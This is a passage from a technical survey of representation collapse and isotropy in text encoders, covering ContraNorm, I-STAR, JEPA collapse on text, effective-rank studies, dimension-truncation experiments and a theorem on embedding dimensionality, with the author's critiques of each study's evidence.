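A training loss normally changes the weights of a network. Guo and colleagues instead ask how the vectors themselves should move to lower $L$. Write $A_{ij} = e^{h_i \cdot h_j/\tau}$ and let $D_i$ be the sum of row $i$ of $A$. The gradient is

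$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_j \left( \frac{A_{ij}}{D_i} + \frac{A_{ij}}{D_j} \right) h_j$$

The fraction $A_{ij}/D_i$ is a softmax over row $i$. The first half of the gradient is therefore a weighted mean of the tokens, exactly like an attention step in which each token serves as its own query, key and value. Guo and colleagues drop the second half, since it has a similar effect on the spectrum. One small step against the remaining gradient, with the constants folded into a step size $s$, gives

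$$H' = H - s\,\mathrm{softmax}(HH^\top)\,H$$

Layer normalization follows, because the subtraction can otherwise shrink every vector without separating any of them.

Attention with a skip connection adds a weighted mean of the tokens to each token, and ContraNorm subtracts one. In the earlier example with two tokens and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each attention layer multiplies the ratio of the tokens' difference to their sum by 0.6. A ContraNorm step with the same weights and $s = 0.2$ multiplies the sum by 0.8 and the difference by 0.96, so the ratio grows by a factor of 1.2. Together they multiply the ratio by 0.72 per layer, which leaves 1.9% of it after twelve layers, compared with 0.2% without ContraNorm. ContraNorm undoes part of the smoothing here, and 0.2 is the largest step that Guo and colleagues tried on BERT. Unlike Zhang and Papyan's Laplacian heads, ContraNorm can't learn to smooth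 where smoothing helps.

They also prove that a simplified version, $H' = (1+s)H - s(HH^\top)H$, raises the effective rank whenever $1 + (1 - \sigma_{\max}^2)s$ is positive, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. This condition is too weak to guarantee an increase. For example, with singular values of 3.3 and 1 and $s = 0.1$, the expression is positive (0.011), but the update shrinks the larger singular value to 0.036 and leaves the other at 1, so the effective rank falls from 1.72 to 1.16. The claim holds when $s$ is small enough that the update preserves the order of the singular values.

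On GLUE, ContraNorm raised BERT's average score from 82.59 to 83.39. The paper's introduction gives 83.54, which comes from choosing the better of two positions for the ContraNorm layer on each task. CoLA and RTE account for about 80% of the gain to 83.39, and the other seven scores rise by 0.05 to 0.53 points. The 2.17-point gain on RTE is about six more correct answers. Guo and colleagues also chose $s$ from five values for each task and report validation scores, so some of the improvement may come from this selection.

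ContraNorm increases average training time by about 10%, from 2,283 to 2,509 seconds. On eight of the nine scores, it beat the simpler option of adding the uniformity term to the training loss. A variant that subtracts similar coordinates instead of similar tokens reached 84.21, but it was trained at twice the learning rate of the other runs.

The benefit of ContraNorm is clearer in deep networks. Guo and colleagues trained BERT variants with 12 to 72 layers on CoLA. The plain versions got much worse with depth, while those with ContraNorm degraded less. Adding ContraNorm to a 24-layer image transformer raised its ImageNet accuracy from 77.69% to 78.67%. Few text encoders are deep enough for the gain to matter much.

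### Training for less isotropy

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, take the opposite approach and find that making vectors less isotropic can help. Their method, I-STAR, adds a term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \text{IsoScore}^*\big)$$

A positive $\lambda$ rewards equal variance in all directions, and a negative one rewards unequal variance. The plain IsoScore comes out too low when a batch has too few tokens, so IsoScore\* mixes the batch's covariance matrix with one from 250,000 tokens of the training data. Leaving out this correction lowered performance by up to about 6%.

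The I-STAR experiments covered BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, each fine-tuned on nine tasks with several values of $\lambda$. Higher isotropy tended to go with lower performance, most clearly on question answering, RTE and STS-B. With negative values of $\lambda$, I-STAR beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 cases and did worse in five. The average gain was only about 0.35 points, and the gains were often within the variation between random seeds. I-STAR also had more settings to tune than the baseline, which tilts the comparison slightly in its favour.

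IsoScore\* ignores the position of the mean, so their result doesn't contradict the case for correcting a narrow cone. They tested that correction separately with CosReg, a 2019 penalty on the average cosine between tokens. CosReg moved the mean of the vectors, mostly in a single coordinate, and left the variance as uneven as before, with IsoScore\* values between 0.004 and 0.007. It did not help overall, and ALBERT's accuracy on RTE fell from 71.34% to 65.99%. A classifier can adapt to a shifted mean, so CosReg may have had little to fix.

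ContraNorm and I-STAR push the vectors in roughly opposite directions, and each improves BERT on the same tasks. The table suggests caution about both.

| Task | BERT, Guo and colleagues | With ContraNorm | BERT, Rudman and Eickhoff | With I-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 55.28 | 58.83 | 59.22 | 59.60 |
| RTE | 68.59 | 70.76 | 62.24 | 62.53 |
| QNLI | 91.51 | 91.78 | 89.49 | 89.51 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 | 93.12 | 92.40 | 92.65 |

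The two studies' plain BERT baselines differ by more than six points on RTE and almost four on CoLA, which is more than either method gains. ContraNorm improves most on CoLA, but it still scores below the other study's plain BERT there. Ordinary fine-tuning choices seem to matter more than either correction.

Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that they tested only fine-tuning, which has few steps to reshape a pretrained model. Isotropy might work differently if it were part of pretraining. But contrastive training of sentence encoders shows a similar pattern. Jung and colleagues also improved SimCSE by lowering its rank late in training. Their average of 78.03 is close to the 78.78 that Zhuo, Sun and colleagues reached by spreading the vectors out more, so gains of this size are poor evidence for either view of the ideal shape.

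### Angular dispersion in machine translation

Tokarchuk, Nachesa and colleagues (2026) apply a spreading term to translation models (*Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion*). The term encourages Wang and Isola's uniformity on the sphere without using negatives. Finding a perfectly even arrangement of many points on a high-dimensional sphere is intractable, but on a circle the points just need to be equally spaced. The method therefore projects the vectors onto random circles around the sphere and penalizes deviations from equal spacing.

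They trained transformers on 34 million pairs of English and German sentences and added the term to one part of the model at a time. The table shows the larger model's BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation, on test sets from 2018 and 2019.

| Where the term acts | English to German, 2018 | 2019 | German to English, 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 41.9 | 31.7 | 43.0 | 39.3 |
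| Decoder output | 41.6 | 31.7 | 42.5 | 39.0 |
| Decoder word embeddings | 42.6 | 32.6 | 43.2 | 39.2 |

Spreading out the word embeddings improved translation by 0.7 and 0.9 points in one direction and by almost nothing in the other. The improvement came largely from rare words. In English to German, the baseline had an F1 score of zero on words that occur fewer than 100 times, and the new model got some of them right. Spreading out the decoder's output did not help. When translations improved, the decoder's output was less diverse than before, so more dispersion in one part of a model can come with less in another.

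The dispersion term matters far more when complete collapse can minimize the training loss. In continuous-output translation, the model predicts the vector of the next word, and the loss is one minus the cosine between the prediction and the word's embedding. If the embeddings are trainable, the model can reduce the loss to zero by giving every word the same vector. In the experiment, it did this and scored 0.0 BLEU from German to English, compared with 33.2 with the dispersion term.

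Freezing random embeddings, which can't collapse, gave 33.9. Frozen embeddings from an ordinary translation model trained with the dispersion term gave 36.6, below the ordinary model's 39.3. Dispersion therefore prevents the collapse, but good fixed targets work better in this setting. To limit computation, Tokarchuk and colleagues apply the term to a random sample of rare words instead of the whole vocabulary.

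### Why joint-embedding prediction collapses on text

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) also predict vectors, but they have been successful for images, video and audio. One encoder processes an input with parts hidden, a second encoder processes the whole input, and a small network predicts the second encoder's vectors for the hidden parts. The second encoder's weights are a slowly moving average of the first's. The loss is the squared error of the prediction and uses no negatives.

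Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, argue that this fails on text because a gap in a sentence usually has several valid completions. The best single prediction under squared error is the average of the possible targets, and the remaining error is their variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - z \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - \bar z \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Var}(z)$$

Here $g$ is the prediction, $z$ the target and $\bar z$ the average target given the visible text. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely to fill a gap, and their vectors are orthogonal with length 1. The best prediction is the midpoint, which corresponds to neither word and has a squared error of 0.5. If the encoder moves the two vectors together until their cosine is 0.9, the error falls to 0.05, and if it merges them completely, the error falls to zero. The loss therefore rewards the encoder for erasing distinctions,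 and no term penalizes this. A hidden image patch is easier to predict from the patches around it than a hidden word is from its context, so merging vectors reduces the loss less.

To test this, they trained a text version on 100,000 web sentences and an image version on 100,000 pictures. The text model became unstable after 9,340 steps, and its effective rank on held-out sentences eventually fell from about 4.66 to 1.57, while the image model's stayed between 4.7 and 4.85. The context's ability to predict the target had levelled off well before the collapse, as it must have if the argument is right. Five runs on different samples of text showed the same order of events.

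The ranks are less decisive than they seem. An effective rank below 5 is very low for an image model with 1,280 dimensions, and the text model was almost as good until the instability. The text model also failed while the learning rate was still rising to its peak of 0.001. Dinh and Vo chose a long warm-up because shorter ones made the model collapse sooner, so step size probably contributed.

The comparison between objectives is stronger evidence. Encoders were trained on three million sentences and frozen, and classifiers were then fitted for film reviews (IMDB, two classes) and natural language inference (SNLI, three classes). The two versions of each sentence were made by either hiding 15 to 20% of the tokens or replacing them with plausible alternatives.

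| Objective | IMDB accuracy | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (predicts hidden words) | 81.9% | 59.7% |
| Barlow Twins, hidden tokens | 64.3% | 45.6% |
| VICReg, hidden tokens | 63.1% | 43.9% |
| BYOL, replaced tokens | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| BYOL, hidden tokens | 50.2% | 34.3% |
| JEPA for text | 50.0% | 33.3% |

The text JEPA performs at chance. BYOL, another method that predicts vectors without negatives, fails in the same way when tokens are missing but not when they are replaced with other words. This fits the explanation well, because replacing a word leaves no gap that could be filled in several ways.

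Barlow Twins and VICReg avoid collapse by design, yet they perform far worse than BERT, and both scored close to zero on two retrieval benchmarks. Preventing collapse keeps the vectors apart but doesn't teach the encoder which differences matter. BERT's objective does, because predicting a probability for every word lets the model give weight to both "tea" and "coffee" while keeping them separate. SimCSE probably does well with so little augmentation because it starts from a model already trained this way. Two recent methods for language models, LLM-JEPA and DLLM-JEPA, keep word prediction in the loss and add vector prediction.

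## Whether collapse measures predict how well an encoder works

If a measure of collapse could predict performance, researchers could choose between encoders without labelled data. There is good evidence that it can for image encoders, but much weaker evidence for text encoders. Even a reliable prediction would not show that collapse causes poor performance, because something else, such as longer training, can change both.

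### Effective rank in image encoders

In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) trained 110 image networks with five self-supervised methods, including SimCLR and VICReg, varying settings such as temperature, learning rate and loss weights within each method. They computed the effective rank of each network's output on 25,600 images and fitted classifiers to its vectors. Within a method, networks with a higher rank tended to be more accurate, including on datasets they weren't trained on.

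Rank also worked for choosing settings. For each setting, Garrido and colleagues compared the value that gave the highest rank with the value that gave the best accuracy on labelled ImageNet pictures. ImageNet accuracy was about 0.3 points lower on average with the values chosen by rank, and 1.3 points lower in the worst of nine cases.

The proposed explanation for the link between rank and accuracy is that a linear classifier cannot raise the rank of its input. If the vectors vary in only 50 directions, so do the classifier's scores, which makes it hard to separate 1,000 classes. The best possible training accuracy therefore rises with the rank until the rank exceeds the number of classes.

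In this account, a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy. An encoder that gave each picture a random vector would have nearly the maximum effective rank, but its vectors would contain no useful information. For this reason, Garrido and colleagues advise comparing ranks only between runs of the same method.

In language models, rank seems to depend more on the training settings than on quality. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small decoders and measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vectors into a score for every word. The best models usually had a high rank, but models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss had ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Larger batches consistently raised the rank without reliably improving the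 model.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether a drop in rank makes a model worse. The small model Pythia-14M gets worse late in training, just as its rank drops sharply, and earlier studies attributed the decline to the drop in rank. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model with almost the same design, neither change occurred. With smaller batches and less text, its rank fell much lower, but its loss still did not get worse. However, when they compressed the models by storing the weights less precisely, the most collapsed ones lost the most performance.

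These results are about weights, not text vectors, so they do not refute *RankMe*. They show how training settings can produce a correlation between rank and performance. Such a correlation is enough for choosing among runs of one method, but it is no reason to expect that raising the rank directly would improve performance.

### Removing half of a text encoder's dimensions

In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) tested how much text encoders depend on having all their dimensions. They evaluated six contrastively trained encoders on 26 tasks (14 retrieval and 12 classification) after deleting a random half of the coordinates from every vector. They repeated this ten times with different random choices. The table shows the average share of the original score retained.

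| Encoder | Dimensions | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| Contriever | 768 | 87.3% | 95.4% |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 95.9% | 97.8% |

Takeshita and colleagues report that removing dimensions lowered performance by less than 10%, which is true in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was Contriever, which lost 12.7% on retrieval. Which dimensions they removed made little difference, and deleting the last half of each vector gave similar results. E5-Mistral kept 90% of its retrieval score after they removed 90% of its dimensions.

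Some of this robustness follows from arithmetic. The cosine of two unit vectors is a sum of $d$ products, one per coordinate. If the coordinates have similar sizes, keeping a random half and doubling the result typically changes the sum by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for 768 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. An error of this size can swap the ranks of two documents with nearly equal scores, but it rarely moves an unrelated document above a relevant one. The estimate fits the small losses of E5-Mistral but doesn't explain why Contriever lost so much more than the other encoders with 768 dimensions.

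### Anisotropy, correlated dimensions and outliers

Takeshita and colleagues considered whether the encoders tolerate truncation because they waste much of their space. If so, the vectors should become less tolerant as contrastive training spreads them out. They trained BERT and T5 contrastively, saved intermediate versions, and measured each version's retrieval score with all dimensions and with half of them. They then correlated the share of the score that survived with three measures of geometry:

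| Measure | T5 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity loss (lower means more spread out) | 0.36 | −0.35 |
| IsoScore (higher means more isotropic) | −0.47 | 0.39 |
| Mean correlation between dimensions | 0.45 | −0.30 |

All three correlations have the expected sign for T5, where the less evenly spread versions kept more of their score, and the opposite sign for BERT. Takeshita and colleagues conclude that neither anisotropy nor correlated dimensions explain the small losses.

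The test is limited because its measurements varied little. T5's IsoScore stayed between about 0.07 and 0.08, and the surviving share stayed between about 98% and 102%. The versions also come from a single training run, so they are not independent observations. In this experiment, geometric changes of this size had no consistent effect on truncation, but a much more collapsed encoder could behave differently.

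Retrieval scores for the full vectors rose as the vectors became more isotropic. Longer training could have caused both, so this is not evidence that isotropy improves retrieval. Jung and colleagues' SimCSE experiment had the same problem, and its correlation between rank and STS score changed sign within one run.

Takeshita and colleagues identified outlier dimensions by averaging the vectors of all their test queries and marking the coordinates more than three standard deviations from the mean. They found between one and five in most encoders and 32 in E5-Mistral. They then compared the effects of deleting the outliers and deleting the same number of other coordinates on nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The difference was at most 0.001 in five encoders, but in E5-Mistral the score was 0.651 after deleting the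 outliers and 0.626 after deleting other coordinates.

Zeroing outliers inside a pretrained model does far more damage, but here the deletion was applied to the encoder's output. The exception also fits Parupudi's study, in which E5-Mistral was the only contrastively trained encoder that had a dominant coordinate and gained from replacing cosine similarity.

Across the 19 encoders in that study, the share of variance in the largest coordinate had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain from the best alternative to the cosine. The correlation remained after Parupudi controlled for how well the cosine worked. Removing the strongest directions erased most of the gain, so the evidence is not only correlational. But the measure predicts how much information the cosine misses, which is narrower than how good the encoder is.

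### Dimensions that lower the score

Takeshita and colleagues propose another explanation for the small losses. They deleted one coordinate at a time and found many whose removal improved the scores. These "degrading dimensions" made up between 27% (Sentence-T5) and 77% (MPNet) of the coordinates on retrieval, and between 32% and 52% on classification. A random half of the coordinates contains both helpful and harmful ones, so the effects of deleting them would partly cancel.

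Chance could produce much of this pattern. Any small change to the vectors reorders a few documents, and on a limited test set this raises the score about as often as it lowers it. For E5-large on classification, deleting a single coordinate changed the average score of 0.714 by at most a few ten-thousandths. Deleting half of the coordinates lowered it by about 0.016, an average of 0.00003 per coordinate, or roughly a tenth of the largest single-coordinate effects. Whether one deletion raises or lowers the score is therefore weak evidence of how useful that coordinate is in general.

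If some coordinates were really harmful, they should lower the score on many datasets. Takeshita and colleagues found that more than 20% of MPNet's coordinates lowered the score on five of 13 retrieval datasets, and that no coordinate of any encoder did so on all 13. Chance alone would give almost the same result. If each coordinate had an independent 40% chance of lowering the score on each dataset, about 22% would do so on exactly five, and practically none on all 13.

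When they also removed only the degrading dimensions, Sentence-T5's retrieval score rose above its original level. Removing only the helpful ones made the scores fall quickly. However, they don't describe a separate set of queries for this test. If they used the same queries to choose the dimensions and score the result, some improvement would follow even if the removed dimensions had hurt retrieval only by chance.

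Deleting one coordinate at a time also misses how coordinates work together. If two coordinates always have the same value and carry information that no other coordinate has, deleting either one changes little, but deleting both loses the information. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that testing combinations would take too much computation. They also do not know how degrading dimensions arise.

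### Training directly on the measures

Training an encoder to score well on a measure also tests whether the measure captures what makes an encoder work well. When Wang and Isola trained on alignment and uniformity alone, image encoders improved but text encoders got worse. *On The Inadequacy of Optimizing Alignment and Uniformity in Contrastive Learning* (Nie and colleagues, 2023) also found that sentence encoders trained this way did worse on STS and overfitted, while those trained with the contrastive loss did not overfit.

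Li, Zhang and Nie (2024) measured the gap using BERT-base in *Towards Better Understanding of Contrastive Sentence Representation Learning*. In the last column, the classification scores for the unmodified losses are calculated from the gains they report, and are rounded.

| Training loss | Average on seven STS benchmarks | Average on seven classification tasks |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 76.25 | 85.8 |
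| Alignment and uniformity | 62.62 | 84.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 65.60 | 85.0 |
| VICReg | 65.53 | 85.0 |
| Alignment and uniformity, modified | 78.40 | 85.1 |

The encoder trained on alignment and uniformity scored about the same on STS as plain BERT with its first and last layers averaged (62.97). On classification, however, it was within 1.5 points of the encoder trained with InfoNCE.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues wrote the gradients of several successful losses in one form:

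$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial h_i} = G \sum_{j \neq i} W_{ij}\,(h_j' - R\,h_i')$$

Here $h_i'$ is the positive of text $i$ and $h_j'$ is a negative. $G$ sets the overall strength of the push, $W_{ij}$ sets how much each negative counts, and $R$ sets how strongly the positive pulls.

In InfoNCE, $G$ is the probability of picking the wrong partner. It falls almost to zero once a text is much closer to its positive than to the negatives, so training practically stops widening the gap. Nie and colleagues call this "gradient dissipation" and believe it prevents overfitting. When the loss is alignment and uniformity, $G$ is always 1, and training keeps widening the gap between matching and other pairs. That hurts performance on STS, where human ratings are graded and many pairs belong somewhere in the middle.

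The two losses differ even more in how they weight negatives. InfoNCE concentrates its weight on the closest negatives, but the uniformity term that Li and colleagues tested gives a negative with a cosine of 0.5 only 2.7 times the weight of one with a cosine of 0. Training with this term therefore mostly pushes apart texts that are already far apart.

Li and colleagues corrected the three parts one after another. Changing $G$ raised the STS average from 62.62 to 64.53, changing the weights raised it to 77.39, and fixing $R$ raised it to 78.40. Changing the weights gave the largest gain, though the size of each gain could depend on the order of the changes. With a different uniformity term, which already concentrates on the nearest negative, changing $G$ alone added 4.7 points.

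These experiments test the effect of changing the training, so they are better evidence about cause than a correlation across encoders. An encoder trained for alignment and uniformity can still rank sentence pairs poorly, because the two terms don't determine how finely it separates texts that are close in meaning.

### Clusters need fewer dimensions than rankings

Clustering texts by topic does not seem to need isotropy. When Ait-Saada and Nadif made BERT and RoBERTa vectors more isotropic after training, clustering did not reliably improve, whether it compared directions or distances. For distances this is partly to be expected, because adding the same vector to every text's vector can push them all into a narrow cone but leaves the distance between any two unchanged.

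Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, make the stronger claim that a set of vectors cannot be both isotropic and well clustered. Clustering requires texts with the same label to lie close together, but they argue that isotropy requires all texts to lie far apart. In four experiments, they trained the vectors themselves together with a linear classifier. As the clusters became tighter, IsoScore fell, with correlations ranging from −0.81 to −0.98.

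The claim is too general. IsoScore compares the variances in different directions and doesn't measure how far apart the texts are overall. A thousand texts whose embeddings are split evenly among the four compass points form four perfect clusters and have an IsoScore of 1.

The conflict appears when there are fewer classes than dimensions. If every text sits at the centre of its class, the embeddings of $C$ classes vary in at most $C-1$ directions, and their IsoScore in $n$ dimensions is at most $(C-2)/(n-1)$. This limit is zero for two classes and 0.49 for 1,000 classes in 2,048 dimensions. This helps reconcile the results for images and text, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while many text classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, have two. A classifier with 1,000 classes keeps gaining from a higher rank long after a two-class classifier has stopped gaining.

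Tsukagoshi and Sasano found the same contrast within single encoders. Some recent encoders take an instruction describing the task along with the text. On the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts, gte-Qwen2's vectors had an IsoScore of 0.0052 with classification instructions and 0.0784 with STS instructions. These scores correspond to about 20 and 280 evenly used dimensions out of 3,584.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano also truncated the vectors. With only two dimensions left, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.34 on classification, above the 75.69 that E5-large scored with all 1,024 of its dimensions. At 128 dimensions, gte-Qwen2 lost 0.8 points on clustering, while E5-large, which takes no task instructions, lost about 13. Retrieval and STS scores fell sooner in all encoders as dimensions were removed.

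Here low isotropy goes with tolerance to truncation, unlike in Takeshita and colleagues' experiment. IsoScore differs 15-fold here, compared with a few hundredths in theirs, so a relationship is easier to detect. But the instruction and the task changed together, and classification with few classes would need few dimensions under any instruction. Mickus and Attieh's experiments suggest that the task shapes the geometry, so low isotropy may show that an encoder has adapted to classification without being why it does well.

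### How the scoring of a task changes the answer

The same vectors can be good for one task and bad for another because researchers score the tasks differently. An STS benchmark ranks all sentence pairs together by cosine and compares the ranking with human ratings, so a cosine of 0.7 has to indicate about the same degree of similarity for every pair. Retrieval ranks documents separately for each query, so cosines don't have to be comparable across queries.

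Suppose one query has a cosine of 0.80 with its relevant document and 0.75 with an irrelevant one, while another query has cosines of 0.60 and 0.55. The relevant document ranks first for both queries, so retrieval is perfect. But if all four pairs are ranked together, the irrelevant pair at 0.75 ranks above the relevant pair at 0.60.

A shared average vector can cause this kind of inconsistency, because texts close to the average score fairly high against everything. Within one search, the query's closeness to the average affects every document equally and can't change their order, so only differences between the documents matter. In an STS benchmark, both texts change from pair to pair, so anisotropy is likely to do more harm to STS than to retrieval, although it can harm both. A system that returns every document above a fixed threshold also needs comparable scores across queries.

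Anisotropy also affects classification less because the fitted classifier can reweight the coordinates and absorb a shift of all vectors into its constant term. That is why deleting BERT's outliers from its output helped on STS but not in classification. In Li and colleagues' results, too, the loss changed scores by almost 14 points on STS but barely changed them on classification.

A classifier cannot recover a direction that the encoder has removed, so dimensional collapse can still matter when there are many classes. In practice, a very weak direction is also hard to use, because the usual penalty on large weights discourages the classifier from amplifying it. Whether a collapse measure's value is good therefore depends on the task. Effective rank is most relevant to classifiers with many classes, and mean cosine is most relevant to tasks that compare scores across pairs of texts.

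### When there are too few dimensions

The robustness to truncation has limits. Takeshita and colleagues also kept only half the dimensions of the final vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder that generates text. Its score on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD 2.0 fell only from 51.87 to 50.07, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 76.4% to about 1%. They do not explain the difference. One likely reason is that a worked solution needs many tokens in a row, each chosen from a truncated vector. If each choice had a 95% chance of being acceptable, a 100-token solution would succeed less than 1% of the time. A text encoder computes its vector once, so errors cannot build up like this.

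A proof also shows that some sets of similarity judgements need many dimensions. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) studies comparisons of the form "item $i$ is closer to $j$ than to $k$". An embedding's accuracy is the share of these comparisons that its distances satisfy. Placing the items at random on a line satisfies half of them on average.

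For every dimension $D$ of at least 240, they prove that there are sets of comparisons that some embedding in $D$ dimensions satisfies completely, but that no embedding in $d$ dimensions can satisfy much better than chance if $d$ is a small enough fraction of $D$. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take $n$ items and draw about $Dn$ comparisons at random, with the answer to each decided by a coin flip.
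2. With reasonable probability, these comparisons contain no contradictory cycles, such as one distance being smaller than a second, the second smaller than a third, and the third smaller than the first. Some embedding in $D$ dimensions can then satisfy them all.
3. An embedding of $n$ items in $d$ dimensions consists of $dn$ numbers, and can fit only on the order of $dn$ unrelated answers. If there are many more comparisons than that, its accuracy on them must stay near that of guessing.

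In the third step, the accuracy is at most $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ when $d \le c\,\varepsilon^2 D$, where $c$ is a constant. Read the other way, the limit on accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{cD}}$$

This bound falls gradually as $d$ shrinks, so it doesn't establish a sudden drop, and the constant doesn't give a specific percentage of lost dimensions at which one would occur. Arvanitakis and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as a sudden collapse and connect it to the steep drop that encoders show after losing about 90% of their dimensions.

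The comparisons in the proof are also random, while meaning is highly regular. Someone who knows that "coffee" is closer to "tea" than to "tractor" can guess the same about "espresso". An encoder can store such regularities in few dimensions, which is why truncation lowers scores so little on ordinary benchmarks. The theorem matters for tasks with very many distinctions that can't be inferred from each other, such as search where the relevance of each document to each query is close to arbitrary.

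The second theorem is about computation and assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard some problems are to approximate. If a small share of the comparisons may be wrong, guaranteeing an accuracy clearly above 50% is NP-hard in any number of dimensions, even when an embedding on a line could satisfy almost all the comparisons. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training often does far better on real data.

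The first theorem applies to dimensional collapse as well as to truncation. If an encoder's vectors lie exactly within a 100-dimensional subspace, their distances are those of a 100-dimensional embedding, even if each vector has 768 numbers. But the theorem's limit depends on the exact number of dimensions, not the effective rank. A direction with very little variance can still determine which of two nearly equal distances is smaller, so an encoder may satisfy many more comparisons than its low effective rank would lead one to expect.
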